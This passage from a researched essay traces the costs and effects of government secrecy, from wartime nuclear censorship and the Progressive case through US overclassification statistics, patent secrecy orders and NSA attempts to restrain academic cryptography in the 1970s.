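The best-known claim about the effect of this censorship concerns graphite, a form of carbon. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In spring 1940 Anderson and Fermi found that carbon absorbs very few. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the measurement, Fermi lost his temper, and George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, persuaded him to keep it secret. German physicists later measured a much higher absorption and turned to heavy water, a rare form of water they never had enough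 of. Weart suggested in 1976 that publishing Fermi's measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reworked both sides' measurements and reached a different view. The German theorist Karl-Heinz Höcker had calculated that a reactor could tolerate an absorption of at most 7.8 millibarns.

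| Measurement | Absorption by carbon, in millibarns |
|---|---|
| Anderson and Fermi, April 1940 | 3.0 |
| Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen, Heidelberg, January 1941 | 7.5, give or take 1 |
| American repeat, 1942 | 4.9 |
| Modern calculation | about 3.2 |

Fermi's famous figure was close to the truth largely because of errors in his method. Bothe's was too high partly because he, like Fermi, used a wrong value for another property of carbon, and partly because his graphite contained boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. If he had seen Fermi's figure, he would have had good reason to suspect his sample. But his colleague Wilhelm Hanle found the boron within months. A German army review acknowledged his finding in February 1942 but still rejected graphite because German industry could not make it pure enough. Germany had lost its imports of American petroleum coke, the best raw material for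 graphite, in January 1940, and its steel mills were short of coke of any kind. The Americans also nearly gave up on graphite before they found an unusually pure coke in Pennsylvania.

So the secret probably kept German physicists from a correct explanation for a matter of months, but it could not have stopped them from building a graphite reactor, because they lacked the materials for one. In *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) also defend Bothe's measurement, but they date the army's choice of heavy water to May 1940. Even if Fermi's result had been published promptly, it would hardly have had time to influence a choice made then. Their date is puzzling, because they also say that the choice rested on Bothe's experiment, which Park and colleagues date to January 1941.

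Popp and colleagues further weaken the case for the censorship by pointing out that Germany never started a bomb programme, even though its scientists had read the McMillan and Abelson letter. Anyone who knew the theory of fission could infer from the letter that a reactor would produce bomb material. German physicists never produced a sound analysis of how a bomb would work, though Popp and colleagues think they were perfectly capable of it, and nobody in authority asked them for one. The censors' worst failure therefore did little visible harm, which makes it hard to credit their successes with stopping a German bomb.

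Weart also noted that withholding Fermi's number may have hurt America's friends. The French scientists who escaped to England were committed to heavy water, and the British followed their lead and regarded carbon as an unlikely choice. They too could have corrected their view if they had seen Fermi's number.

### What Soviet physicists learned from silence and from spies

Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium can split spontaneously, wanted his country to resume the nuclear research that the German invasion had interrupted. According to a New York Review of Books review of David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb*, he noticed that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics. He correctly concluded that the Americans had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet one. Igor Golovin, a colleague of the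 Soviet project's head, Igor Kurchatov, gave a similar account to the American weapons scientist Herbert York. In a passage from York quoted by JF Ptak Science Books, Golovin said that the lack of any American response to Flerov's discovery helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were working on a bomb.

Breit's committee had hidden the methods, but the sudden gap in publications revealed that there was something to hide. Researchers in a busy field easily notice such a gap, and the censors could have avoided it only by publishing harmless or misleading papers, which would have moved them from withholding towards deception.

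The inference may not have mattered much by itself, because Moscow had better sources. Holloway recounts in *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018) that in October 1941 a British spy passed on a secret British report, which concluded that a bomb was feasible within a few years. Moscow did nothing with it. German troops were approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran Soviet intelligence, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a small project in September 1942, after separate information arrived about German work, and turned it into a crash programme only after the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945. The bombing proved to everyone that an atomic bomb could work, which censorship could no longer hide.

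Soviet physicists also learned from open publication. In 1940 Rudolf Peierls published a paper in a Cambridge journal on how to calculate the critical mass, the amount of material a chain reaction needs. He wondered at the time whether he should publish it. Two Soviet physicists used the paper to work out that a bomb would need far less uranium than most people had supposed.

Estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet Union are fairly modest. The most valuable spy was Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bombs. In 1950 Gordon Dean, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, estimated that Fuchs had saved the Soviets one to two years, according to the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a more recent estimate of six months to two years. According to Salon's *The spy who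 changed everything* (2017), Flerov said one or two years at most, though he had an interest in crediting scientists.

Secrecy also limited how the Soviets could use stolen material. Kurchatov could not tell his colleagues about the spies, so he suggested promising lines of work at seminars and let them repeat the research, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). Some of the stolen information was also wrong. Fuchs passed on early American ideas for a hydrogen bomb. Holloway reports in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* that Soviet scientists pursued one of these ideas in vain until early 1954. The Americans had abandoned it as unworkable about three years earlier.

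### Secret from birth

American wartime press censorship had also been voluntary, as Alex Wellerstein recounts in Physics Today. By early 1946 nobody was sure what the law allowed. One group of physicists ran into trouble after sending a publisher a book, even though they insisted that a competent colleague could work out everything in it from recent journals and the government's published account of the bomb project.

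Congress created a new legal category, Restricted Data, in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The revised Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy. Information that fits this definition is classified automatically, without the government decision that ordinary classification requires, though the government can remove it from the category. This is popularly known as the born-secret rule.

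Read literally, the Act's definition covers even a physicist who works alone from library books, with no government contract, clearance or leaked information. The Act made secrecy the default for everyone, including people who had never agreed to it, whereas Breit had relied on his colleagues' consent, and an author could have ignored him without breaking any law.

### The Nth Country Experiment

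In 1964 the Livermore laboratory in California, which designs nuclear weapons, tested how much protection that secrecy gave. American analysts had been asking which country would get the bomb next, and they called this unknown country the Nth country. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that obtains government records, has published the records of the experiment that the government has released.

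The laboratory gave the job to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished doctorates in physics. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They had to produce a credible design for a weapon that would give a small country real influence over its neighbours. They could use Livermore's computers but had to work only from unclassified literature. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give them a hint through a facial expression. They also needed security clearances, because any weapon design would be classified as soon as they thought of it.

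The experiment was meant to last a year but took about three. The physicists completed their first full design by the end of 1965 and their final report in December 1966, after what the laboratory counted as three person-years of work. Experts then assessed a hypothetical test of the design. Dobson and Selden learned only after briefing officials around the country that their bomb would probably have produced an explosion of the same order of magnitude as the one at Hiroshima.

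The result shows that by 1967 classification no longer kept a workable design from a few able physicists. Unlike the wartime scientists, the three knew that a bomb was possible, and they had two decades of new literature on explosives and reactors. But James Frank, the Livermore weapons designer who edited their report, placed them in the top quartile of American physics doctorates and doubted that just any three physicists would have succeeded. They also did not make or machine plutonium or build anything, and such work depends on practical skills that are hard to learn from paper. They saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing.

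At the time, officials classified everything about the team's work except that it had used only open sources and that it had succeeded. When reviewers later released the report, they blacked out even the list of public works the team had read. Withholding the list made some sense, because it would save a newcomer much of the searching.

### *United States v. The Progressive*

In 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance journalist who had never held a security clearance, challenged the born-secret rule by trying to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works in *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin. *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* (Wilson, 2021) describes how Morland, who had little training in physics, interviewed weapons scientists and read encyclopedia articles, one of them by Teller. He wanted to show that official secrecy gave citizens a false sense of security and kept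 them out of a debate about weapons that could kill them.

On 27 February an editor sent the article to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical accuracy. The department replied that a significant part was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine declined, the government sued on 8 March, and the next day a federal judge temporarily barred publication.

The magazine argued that any diligent reader could find the information, and that the Constitution forbids the government from stopping publication in advance except in the most extreme circumstances. In a defence affidavit collected in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, the witness noted that the basic secret took up eleven lines of the manuscript and argued that competent scientists could derive it from public sources. The government answered that some of the material had never been public, and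 that even public facts can become dangerous when someone selects and combines them correctly.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Warren (1979) sided with the government. He thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get a hydrogen bomb sooner, though he did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide, since building the bomb also requires a large industry and many skilled people. He saw no reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy. His main argument was that wrongly silencing the magazine could be corrected later, while wrongly allowing publication might contribute to a nuclear war. He offered the parties a panel of scientists, journalists and a lawyer to negotiate the cuts, and when that failed he issued a preliminary injunction.

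This reasoning is hard to confine to hydrogen bombs, because the possibility of annihilation can make almost any restriction look justified if nobody has to estimate how much publication raises its probability. Warren had expert support. The physicist Hans Bethe swore that the key ideas were not in the public literature, and the Secretary of Defense said that publication would substantially raise the risk of the weapon spreading and lead to its use or to threats. But Warren never estimated in his opinion how much more likely the article would make a nuclear war.

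The lawsuit also drew attention to the information it was meant to conceal. The magazine had asked the government whether the article was accurate, and by suing, the government more or less confirmed that it was. Warren found, in a published opinion, that the article contained concepts vital to the bomb and that no correct description of the American design was public. Any foreign weapons scientist now knew that Morland's account was worth reading and that its sources were open.

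The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)* recounts that other newspapers then published the information, the government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November 1979. An injunction against one magazine could not stop others from rediscovering the information independently.

Because the case collapsed, no higher court decided whether Congress can make a private person's ideas secret as soon as they exist. Warren held that the Act covered magazines and was neither vague nor too broad. But he also found that publication would do direct, immediate and irreparable harm, and said this harm would have justified an injunction even without the Act. His decision therefore does not settle what should happen when someone publishes Restricted Data that is plainly harmless, or when the government cannot prove such harm.

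### Controlling material instead of knowledge

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. By the end of 1979 six countries had openly tested a nuclear weapon. Secrecy about design can't be the main reason for the slow spread, since three young physicists had produced a credible bomb design from public information by 1967. Many governments chose not to build a bomb, and those that wanted one faced the much harder job of producing fissile material, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that sustains the explosion.

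The wartime budget gives an idea of how much harder that was. By Popp and colleagues' figures, the plants that enriched uranium and made plutonium cost about $1.6 billion of the American project's roughly $2 billion, while Los Alamos cost about $74 million, less than 4%. In its report, the Nth Country team also identified plutonium production as the main expense, at about $60 million for a reactor and processing plants and $10 million a year to run them. Such plants are large, employ hundreds of people and consume tonnes of uranium, so outsiders have a chance of detecting them and inspectors can keep count of physical material.

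The Soviet project's main constraint was also material. In August 1945 its leaders did not know where they would get enough uranium. Soviet scientists had found a hundred tonnes of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and Kurchatov estimated that this saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. Estimates of the time saved by everything Fuchs stole are comparable.

Control of material can fail as well. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, tried to keep the world's uranium in Western hands and claimed in December 1945 to control about 90% of it. The ore he thought scarce turned out to be fairly common once governments looked for it. The Soviet Union found large deposits in its zone of Germany and tested a bomb in 1949. The difficulty of turning ore into bomb material has been the more durable barrier.

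Producing material for a bomb is difficult partly because it takes specialized knowledge, and secrecy about production may have been more useful than secrecy about bomb design. Efficient centrifuges for enriching uranium took decades to develop, and the Act's definition of Restricted Data covers the production of material as well as weapons. Design secrecy still matters against a group that steals its material, since that group would not need to produce it. Selden later said that a terrorist group with enough skill and resources could certainly build a bomb.

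Some other dangerous knowledge does not depend on a comparable material that can be controlled. Someone who learns how to exploit a flaw in common software needs little more than a computer, so once the method becomes known, defenders must rely on repairing the software.

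## What overclassification has cost in the United States

Apart from nuclear weapons, much of what the US government keeps secret concerns military operations, intelligence and diplomacy. Few critics would publish all of it, but they object to overclassification, in which officials classify information whose release would do no real damage, or keep information classified after the danger has passed. *Statement of Elizabeth Goitein* (Goitein, 2023), testimony to a Senate committee, lists seven official reviews between 1956 and 1997 that touched on the problem, all of which found too much secrecy.

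### A system that stopped counting

The last full set of figures, including the count of 49 million derivative decisions, covers fiscal year 2017. The Information Security Oversight Office's *2017 Report to the President* estimated that the government spent $18.39 billion on classification that year and that companies with classified contracts spent another $1.49 billion. The largest costs were for vetting staff, guarding buildings, protecting computer systems and managing the programme. A government that classified only what it needed to would still have to pay for these things, so the total doesn't measure what overclassification costs.

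The Federation of American Scientists' *Information Security Oversight Office* page reports that the office suspended its collection of classification statistics for 2018, and its director again waived the forms for counting decisions and costs in 2020. For fiscal year 2024, the office published neither a count of decisions nor a total cost, and it warned that the cost data it did receive were unreliable. Agencies reported spending $1.5 billion on security clearance investigations in 2021, about $300 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024. The office could not tell whether these swings reflected changes in spending or only in accounting.

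In fiscal year 2024, the panel that hears classification appeals decided 14 requests for declassification and closed 44 others on administrative grounds, while about 1,200 were waiting. At that rate, it would need roughly 20 years to clear the backlog, even if nobody filed another appeal. One of the 14, which has a 2014 case number, concerned American involvement in Laos in 1961. An agency had withheld the documents in full, and the panel released all of them.

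### Guesses from people who have seen the secrets

People often say that 50% to 90% of classified material does not need to be secret, a range that The Nation's *The Original Sin Is We Classify Too Much* attributes to insiders. The lower figure comes in large part from one exchange at a 2004 hearing of the House Committee on Government Reform. The chairman, Christopher Shays, asked each witness whether the overclassified share was closer to 10% or 90%. Carol Haave, a senior Defense Department security official, said she did not know, and when Shays pressed her, she replied, "How about if I say 50/50?"

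William Leonard, who then ran the oversight office, put the share above half, but his estimate also included information that he thought officials should release, even though it met the formal criteria for secrecy, because keeping it secret did more harm than good. The 90% figure comes from Rodney McDaniel, a National Security Council official under President Reagan, who estimated that only a tenth of classification protected legitimate secrets. None of these officials cited a random sample of documents, but their professional judgement deserves some weight because it ran against their own institutions' habits.

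The few actual counts disagree widely, mostly because different people chose the documents and judged them.

| Documents examined | What reviewers decided |
|---|---|
| Historical records that agencies had withdrawn from public access at the National Archives | 24% of withdrawals clearly inappropriate, another 12% questionable |
| 721 formal challenges to classification, 2017 | 8% overturned in whole or part |
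| 33 documents in appeals the panel decided, 2024 | 79% released in whole or part |

The first row comes from an official audit described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Archive Audit Suggests Overclassification is Rampant*. It is the closest of the three to a proper sample, but it covers only old records that agencies had deliberately removed. The other two rows cover documents that somebody thought worth disputing. Nobody can responsibly extend any of these rates to the tens of millions of decisions agencies make each year.

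William Crowell, who had worked on a congressional commission on secrecy, gave a more useful answer at the 2004 hearing. He thought officials mostly classified advanced technology correctly at first but kept it secret too long, given how fast technology moves. He said much the same about intelligence sources and methods, estimating that about 80% were properly classified at the start. He was much more critical of how agencies treat the conclusions of intelligence analysis, which he thought they could often release without revealing their sources. A Defense Department science task force had gone further in 1970, suggesting that the volume of classified scientific and technical information could shrink by as much as 90%. The two views may be compatible, since information that was classified correctly but kept secret too long can come to make up most of what is classified.

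### Why officials choose secrecy

An analyst who leaves a sensitive paragraph unmarked may lose her clearance and her job, but nothing happens to her if she marks a harmless one Secret. She therefore has good reason to mark a paragraph even if she thinks there is only a small chance that it is sensitive. Under the executive order, officials are not supposed to classify when they have significant doubt, but according to Goitein nobody has ever faced serious consequences for classifying something wrongly, and agencies have no mechanism for identifying the people who do it.

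A former intelligence officer described the same imbalance in The Bulwark's *The Practical Perils of Overclassification*. He had disciplined service members who mishandled secrets, even by accident, but never one who overclassified a document. Poor instructions add to the problem. Of the nine classification guides that the oversight office examined in 2024, three gave no specific reasons for secrecy or were too vague to settle the matter, so whoever was using the guide had to decide.

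Some classification decisions have been absurd. The Navy kept a wartime report on shark attacks secret until 1958, although most of the attacks dated from before the war and the report included an article from a 1916 museum magazine. In 2006 an American diplomat in Russia classified a paragraph explaining which family holds the reception on each day of a Dagestani wedding. Classifying this material did little direct harm, but it took up the time of people who also had real secrets to protect.

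### Patents under wartime secrecy orders

Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, measured how secrecy can harm science and industry. In July 1940 Congress allowed the US patent office to suspend patents and order inventors to keep their applications secret. From 1941, an inventor who disclosed an invention under an order risked two years in prison, and there was no appeal. Four agencies reviewed the applications. The patent office issued an order as soon as one agency recommended it, but lifting an order required all four to agree and could take up to six months. One agency could therefore keep a harmless invention secret by mistake, even if the other three recognized the mistake.

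The office issued about 11,200 orders during the war, covering roughly one application in 25. Many of the orders were in fields such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber, many of which had commercial as well as military uses. The office cancelled nearly all the orders on 30 November 1945, so an invention submitted in 1940 might have stayed secret for five years and a similar one submitted in 1945 for only a few months. Gross used this difference to estimate the effect of longer secrecy.

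He identified 8,475 of the secret applications in archives, and 6,353 of them had become patents by 1979. He left out the atomic bomb project, whose patents mostly stayed secret after the war. He then compared the secret patents with others in the same technical class and filing year, and with 13,131 patents that officials had considered for secrecy but did not make secret.

Gross measured follow-on invention by checking whether later patents cited each patent as related earlier work. Among inventors without contracts from the government's wartime research office, inventions that had stayed secret longer were cited less often. Secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited than those from 1940, after he adjusted for how ordinary patents from the same years fared. The shortfall was concentrated among inventions filed three or four years later and then faded, so Gross concluded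 that the country lost a generation of follow-on work but did not lose the ideas permanently. He found no such effect for government contractors, who could ask permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers.

Companies with a high share of secret patent applications in a field were also more likely to stop patenting in it, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Small firms and firms without government research contracts accounted for most of the effect. Gross could not be certain whether these companies stopped inventing in the field or just stopped applying for patents. He leaned towards the first, because large firms find it easier to rely on trade secrets and would have reacted more strongly if companies had only stopped applying.

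To measure commercial use, Gross took 572 new chemical terms from the titles of wartime patents and searched for them in the product catalogues of Du Pont, then the largest American chemical manufacturer. About a tenth of the terms from patents that officials had never reviewed for secrecy appeared in the catalogues. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946, but by 1949 they were about as common as the others. This evidence comes from one company, and customers may have bought substitutes from others in the meantime.

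The orders did keep technology out of view. Gross counted how often 1,143 word stems that first appeared in the titles of wartime patents were used in other patents and in books. Until 1945, words from secret patents appeared no more often than words from open ones. When the orders ended, use of the words from secret patents jumped and stayed high. Other wartime security rules were also in force, so the whole effect can't be attributed to the orders. Word counts also can't show whether a foreign government obtained the inventions through spies, as the Soviet Union did with the atomic bomb.

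Citations are an imperfect measure, partly because American patents did not list them until 1947. Officials also chose the more important inventions for secrecy. Gross reduced this second problem by comparing inventions kept secret for longer and shorter periods, and the pattern held when he tracked new words instead of citations. The findings are strong evidence that long, widespread secrecy slows later invention, but they do not show that it did more harm than good in a world war. They also provide little evidence about the effects of recent secrecy orders, which are much rarer. Between 2005 and 2015 the patent office issued 1,171 orders among 5.8 million applications, about one in 5,000.

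### What citizens and courts did not learn

Overclassification has also kept information from people who had a right to act on it. In the 1940s, doctors working with the US bomb project injected hospital patients with plutonium to study how the body handles it, mostly without their informed consent. In 1947 an official of the Atomic Energy Commission, which had taken over the project, instructed colleagues to withhold any document about human experiments that might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits, and to classify it "secret". He was deliberately protecting the government from the public and from people who might sue, including the patients, who could not sue over something they did not know had happened.

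Courts have often accepted the government's secrecy claims without checking them. In 1948 a B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret electronic equipment, killing nine people, three of them civilian engineers. The engineers' widows sued and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused, saying that releasing it would endanger national security, and in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) the Supreme Court upheld the refusal without reading the report. That decision became the foundation of the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep evidence out of court. The daughter of one of the engineers obtained the declassified report around 2000. It contained no details of the secret equipment, but it showed that the Air Force had failed to fit heat shields meant to prevent engine fires.

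The families went back to court and accused the government of fraud. A federal appeals court ruled against them in 2005, holding that the Air Force might have meant to protect information about the bomber itself, which was still in service at the time of the original case. Even if it did, a judge could have read the report in private in 1950, withheld any sentences that would help an enemy, and given the widows the rest.

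The government made a more specific prediction of harm in the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, when it asked the Supreme Court to stop newspapers from publishing what Daniel Ellsberg had leaked. Solicitor General Erwin Griswold, who argued the case, reviewed the items the agencies most wanted to protect, quickly concluded that most posed no serious threat, and defended only a fraction of them. The government lost. In a 1989 Washington Post article, *Secrets Not Worth Keeping*, Griswold wrote that he had never seen any trace of a threat to national security from the papers' publication.

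Griswold's admission carries weight because he had argued the government's case, but it covers only the material the newspapers had. Ellsberg had held back four volumes on diplomatic negotiations because he did not want to interfere with attempts to end the war. Publication was therefore harmless partly because Ellsberg withheld some material and partly because the government had exaggerated the danger.

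### What officials did not tell one another

Secrecy can also damage the security it is meant to protect. Shays told the 2004 hearing that in 1991 he had learned of a classified inspector general study that found 40% of the military's chemical protection masks leaked. The Army disputed the finding for six years. Shays knew that soldiers were relying on masks that might not work, but he could not legally tell them. An enemy might have exploited the information, which is a real reason for caution but a much weaker reason for leaving the masks in use while officials argued.

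The 9/11 Commission found that security rules encouraged overclassification and kept information in separate compartments. Unredacted, a blog about government records, recounts the commission's example that the National Security Agency had information that could have identified Nawaf al Hazmi, one of the future hijackers, in January 2000, but did not distribute it. Officials can correctly keep information from the public and still fail to give it to a colleague who needs it. The commission mainly criticized the need-to-know rule, because nobody can reliably predict which colleague will recognize a name.

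The Moynihan Commission, a bipartisan congressional inquiry chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, reported in 1997 that officials too often used classification to keep the public from understanding how they made policy. It also argued, in a line quoted by the Center for American Progress, that "secrets can be protected more effectively if secrecy is reduced overall." One reason is that a government with more secrets has to clear more people to handle them. Haave estimated in 2004 that the Defense Department alone had about two million cleared people. Another reason is that staff who see trivial documents marked Secret become careless with the important ones.

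### The government's case and the mosaic argument

Officials have some good replies. Haave pointed out that commanders have sound reasons to classify plans during an operation, even if most of the details are harmless once it ends. Agencies can also point to a fall in new secrets, from 258,633 reported original classification decisions in 2005 to 53,425 in 2015. But the Federation of American Scientists (2016) noted that these figures were estimates and that the State Department's inspector general had cast doubt on the department's count. The reported number rose by 49% in 2017, and original decisions are a tiny fraction of all classification decisions.

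A stronger reply is that releasing a fact can reveal how the government learned it. Leonard offered this defence when Shays complained about a terrorism alert in December 2003. Officials had briefed Congress on threats to flights from Europe and to large public events but would not describe them in an open hearing. Shays said that every member and staff aide who heard the briefing had told him they would not take such a flight. He argued that the terrorists already knew their own plan, so the secrecy kept it only from the passengers. But plotters can infer from an overly specific warning that someone is listening to them, and they may then change their plans or find the informant. If the officials made a mistake, it was to treat this risk as a reason to say almost nothing when they could have given a general warning about flights.

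The most far-reaching defence, known as the mosaic argument, is that harmless pieces of information can be harmful when combined. The Supreme Court accepted a version of it in *CIA v. Sims* (1985), reasoning that a trivial detail may help a foreign intelligence service make sense of other details. The argument is sometimes right, as the Livermore bomb design showed.

If officials can withhold a document because it might reveal a secret when combined with other information, and they don't have to identify that information, they can withhold anything. Outsiders who haven't seen the other information can't rebut them. After publishing the total intelligence budgets for 1997 and 1998, the CIA insisted that the totals for earlier years, back to 1947, had to stay secret, though it is hard to believe that a figure from 1947 was more dangerous than a current one. The 9/11 Commission later recommended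 publishing the budget total, and since 2007 the law has required the government to do so each year.

Government analysts also have to combine scattered facts, and secrecy keeps some of those facts from them as well as from the enemy. The name of a future hijacker was one of them. Any assessment of the risk that an adversary will combine two facts should therefore include the chance that a friendly analyst would have combined them first.

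A fair way to test a mosaic claim is to make the agency explain how the pieces combine to someone who has a clearance but works elsewhere. The interagency appeals panel comes close to this, and Leonard estimated in 2004 that it overruled agencies, at least in part, about 60% of the time. He thought a group took a less parochial view than the agency that owned the secret. Courts, he said, almost always deferred to the executive. The appeals are not a random sample, but even a panel with no general objection to secrecy found that agencies had often withheld too much.

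### Reform in 2025 and 2026

President Obama's 2009 order still governs classification. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the release of the remaining files on the assassinations of John F. Kennedy, Robert F. Kennedy and Martin Luther King Jr., but his order did not change how officials classify information or review what is already classified.

Smaller changes have gone ahead. For 2025, the oversight office planned shorter, more frequent inspections that would include its reviews of classification guides. Several agencies are also testing software to speed up declassification. By June 2024, the State Department had used AI to help review 450,000 diplomatic cables, and in July 2025 the CIA demonstrated its own tools to the Public Interest Declassification Board.

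Faster reading will remove only part of the delay. Goitein explains that, despite the 25-year rule, every agency with an interest in a document may insist on reviewing it before it is released. Software that sorts one department's cables does not make other agencies agree to release them. It also does not change the incentives of an official who fears being blamed for a harmful release but not for a needless delay.

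The board's own proposals for wider reform, including a central system for managing classified records, have not gone beyond recommendations. It spent 2025 studying overclassification and the lack of common standards across agencies. A government shutdown delayed its public meeting on the 9/11 records from October to January 2026. Members of both chambers of Congress have asked it to review particular records, and it expected to send its recommendations to the President during 2026.

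## Academic cryptography and the NSA, 1970 to 2000

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's own. In the 1970s it went beyond keeping the government's own papers secret and tried to restrain researchers who had never worked for it or used its secrets. Cryptography, the science of codes, had been almost entirely a government business since the Second World War, but by the early 1970s banks and computer companies needed it too.

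### How public-key encryption works

Two people who wanted to exchange encrypted messages used to need a shared secret key, a number used to both encrypt and decrypt them, and somebody had to deliver it safely. This was practical for embassies but not for a shop with a million customers. In November 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way to avoid delivering a secret key. Each person has a public key, which anyone may use to encrypt a message to them, and a matching private key, which is the only key that can decrypt it.

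Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) supplied a practical method, RSA, in 1977. It relies on two prime numbers being easy to multiply but hard to recover from their product. Suppose a recipient picks the primes 2 and 11 and publishes their product, 22, together with the number 3. To send the message 4, a stranger calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 22 and sends the remainder, 20. The recipient calculates 20⁷, divides by 22 and gets the original message, 4, as the remainder. The private number 7 works because 3 × 7 is one more than a multiple of (2 − 1) × (11 − 1), so anyone who knows the two primes can calculate it. Anybody can split 22 into its primes, but RSA used primes of about 100 digits, and nobody knew a practical way to recover those.

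The keys also work in the opposite order. The owner can lock a message with the private key, creating a digital signature that anyone can check with the public key to confirm that the message came from the owner.

### A warning letter and two secrecy orders

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers about its conference at Cornell University that October. He warned that papers on encryption fell under the rules for exporting weapons and that publishing them without permission could be a crime. Meyer gave only a home address, but journalists at *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. A Senate committee concluded that he had acted alone. Johnson (1998), in *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*, a history written for NSA staff, agrees that he acted alone but adds that he had been promoting the same idea inside the agency,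 which was considering it along with other options.

Hellman had earlier tried to avoid a clash by asking NSA staff which topics to stay away from, but they would not say. Three days before the conference, Stanford's lawyer advised him that publishing was legal. According to Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014), the lawyer added that the university would defend the researchers but could not go to jail for them. Hellman presented two graduate students' work himself because a tenured professor could better survive a long court case. Nobody was prosecuted. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) reports that in May 1978 the Justice Department told the President's science adviser that using the export rules to restrain privately developed cryptographic ideas was unconstitutional. The opinion was not binding, and the rules stayed in force.

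The NSA had clearer powers over inventors, because the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 had extended wartime patent secrecy into peacetime. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order under which he faced two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he disclosed the encryption device he had tried to patent. Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle received a similar order for an inexpensive voice scrambler. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that Davida's order gave no justification, end date or route of appeal. After protests and press coverage, the government lifted Davida's order in June and Nicolai's in October.

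Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, the NSA's director from July 1977, called the Davida order a bureaucratic error because the material was already in print. He had approved the Nicolai order himself. An internal NSA account, quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier (2021), *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s*, shows that both the agency's research directorate and its code-making side opposed it. One senior official pointed out that the technique was already widely known. The operations directorate wanted secrecy, and Inman decided to resolve the doubt in favour of national security. Under the 2009 order on classification, officials are meant to resolve doubt against secrecy.

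*The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a report by the House Committee on Government Operations, found that no court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was appropriate. In 1981 an NSA lecturer told the agency's own staff that people who favoured classification were quite capable of claiming irreparable harm where there was little or none, and had done so over patents for trivial devices.

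### Inman's case for restraint

The NSA had serious reasons for concern. Foreign governments might adopt ciphers it could not break, or learn from published research that their existing ciphers were weak. Someone might also publish a method that worked against American codes, though the staff lectures treated this as less likely than the other dangers. Such a method could remain useful for years because codes are slow to replace. Wallerstein notes that some American equipment still in use in 1982 dated from soon after the Second World War, and that the NSA was designing machines to last until 2030.

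Some NSA officials wanted to do nothing, because any public argument would prompt poorer countries to buy better code machines. Inman first preferred legislation. His lawyers drafted a bill for a board that could restrict cryptographic information for up to five years, with prison for violators, but the bill made no progress. In January 1979 he gave the first public speech by an NSA director, arguing that unrestricted publication could damage intelligence and asking academics to help find a compromise.

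The NSA also tried to influence research through grants. It reviewed cryptography proposals sent to the National Science Foundation, the main public funder of basic research. These reviews were a poor way to catch breakthroughs. Reviewers had let through the grant that led to RSA because Rivest described his plans too generally for them to see the threat. In 1980 the foundation told Adleman that it would not fund parts of his next project, which the NSA wanted to fund instead. He feared that the NSA would classify the results and refused its money. The foundation eventually paid, on condition that he let it review potentially classifiable results for up to 60 days before he published them.

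### The Public Cryptography Study Group

At Inman's request, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, convened nine people to look for a compromise. They included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The group did not seek security clearances, so it could not judge the evidence for secrecy. It therefore accepted the need for some restraint as a working assumption. It rejected compulsory review and in 1981 recommended a trial of voluntary review.

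Under this system, authors would send a manuscript to the NSA when they submitted it to a journal. The agency would return it promptly with any requests for changes, cuts or delay. It would explain these requests as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Authors and journals could ignore the result. Davida, the only dissenter, argued that nobody could reliably separate basic mathematics from knowledge useful against real systems, and that a voluntary scheme might become compulsory.

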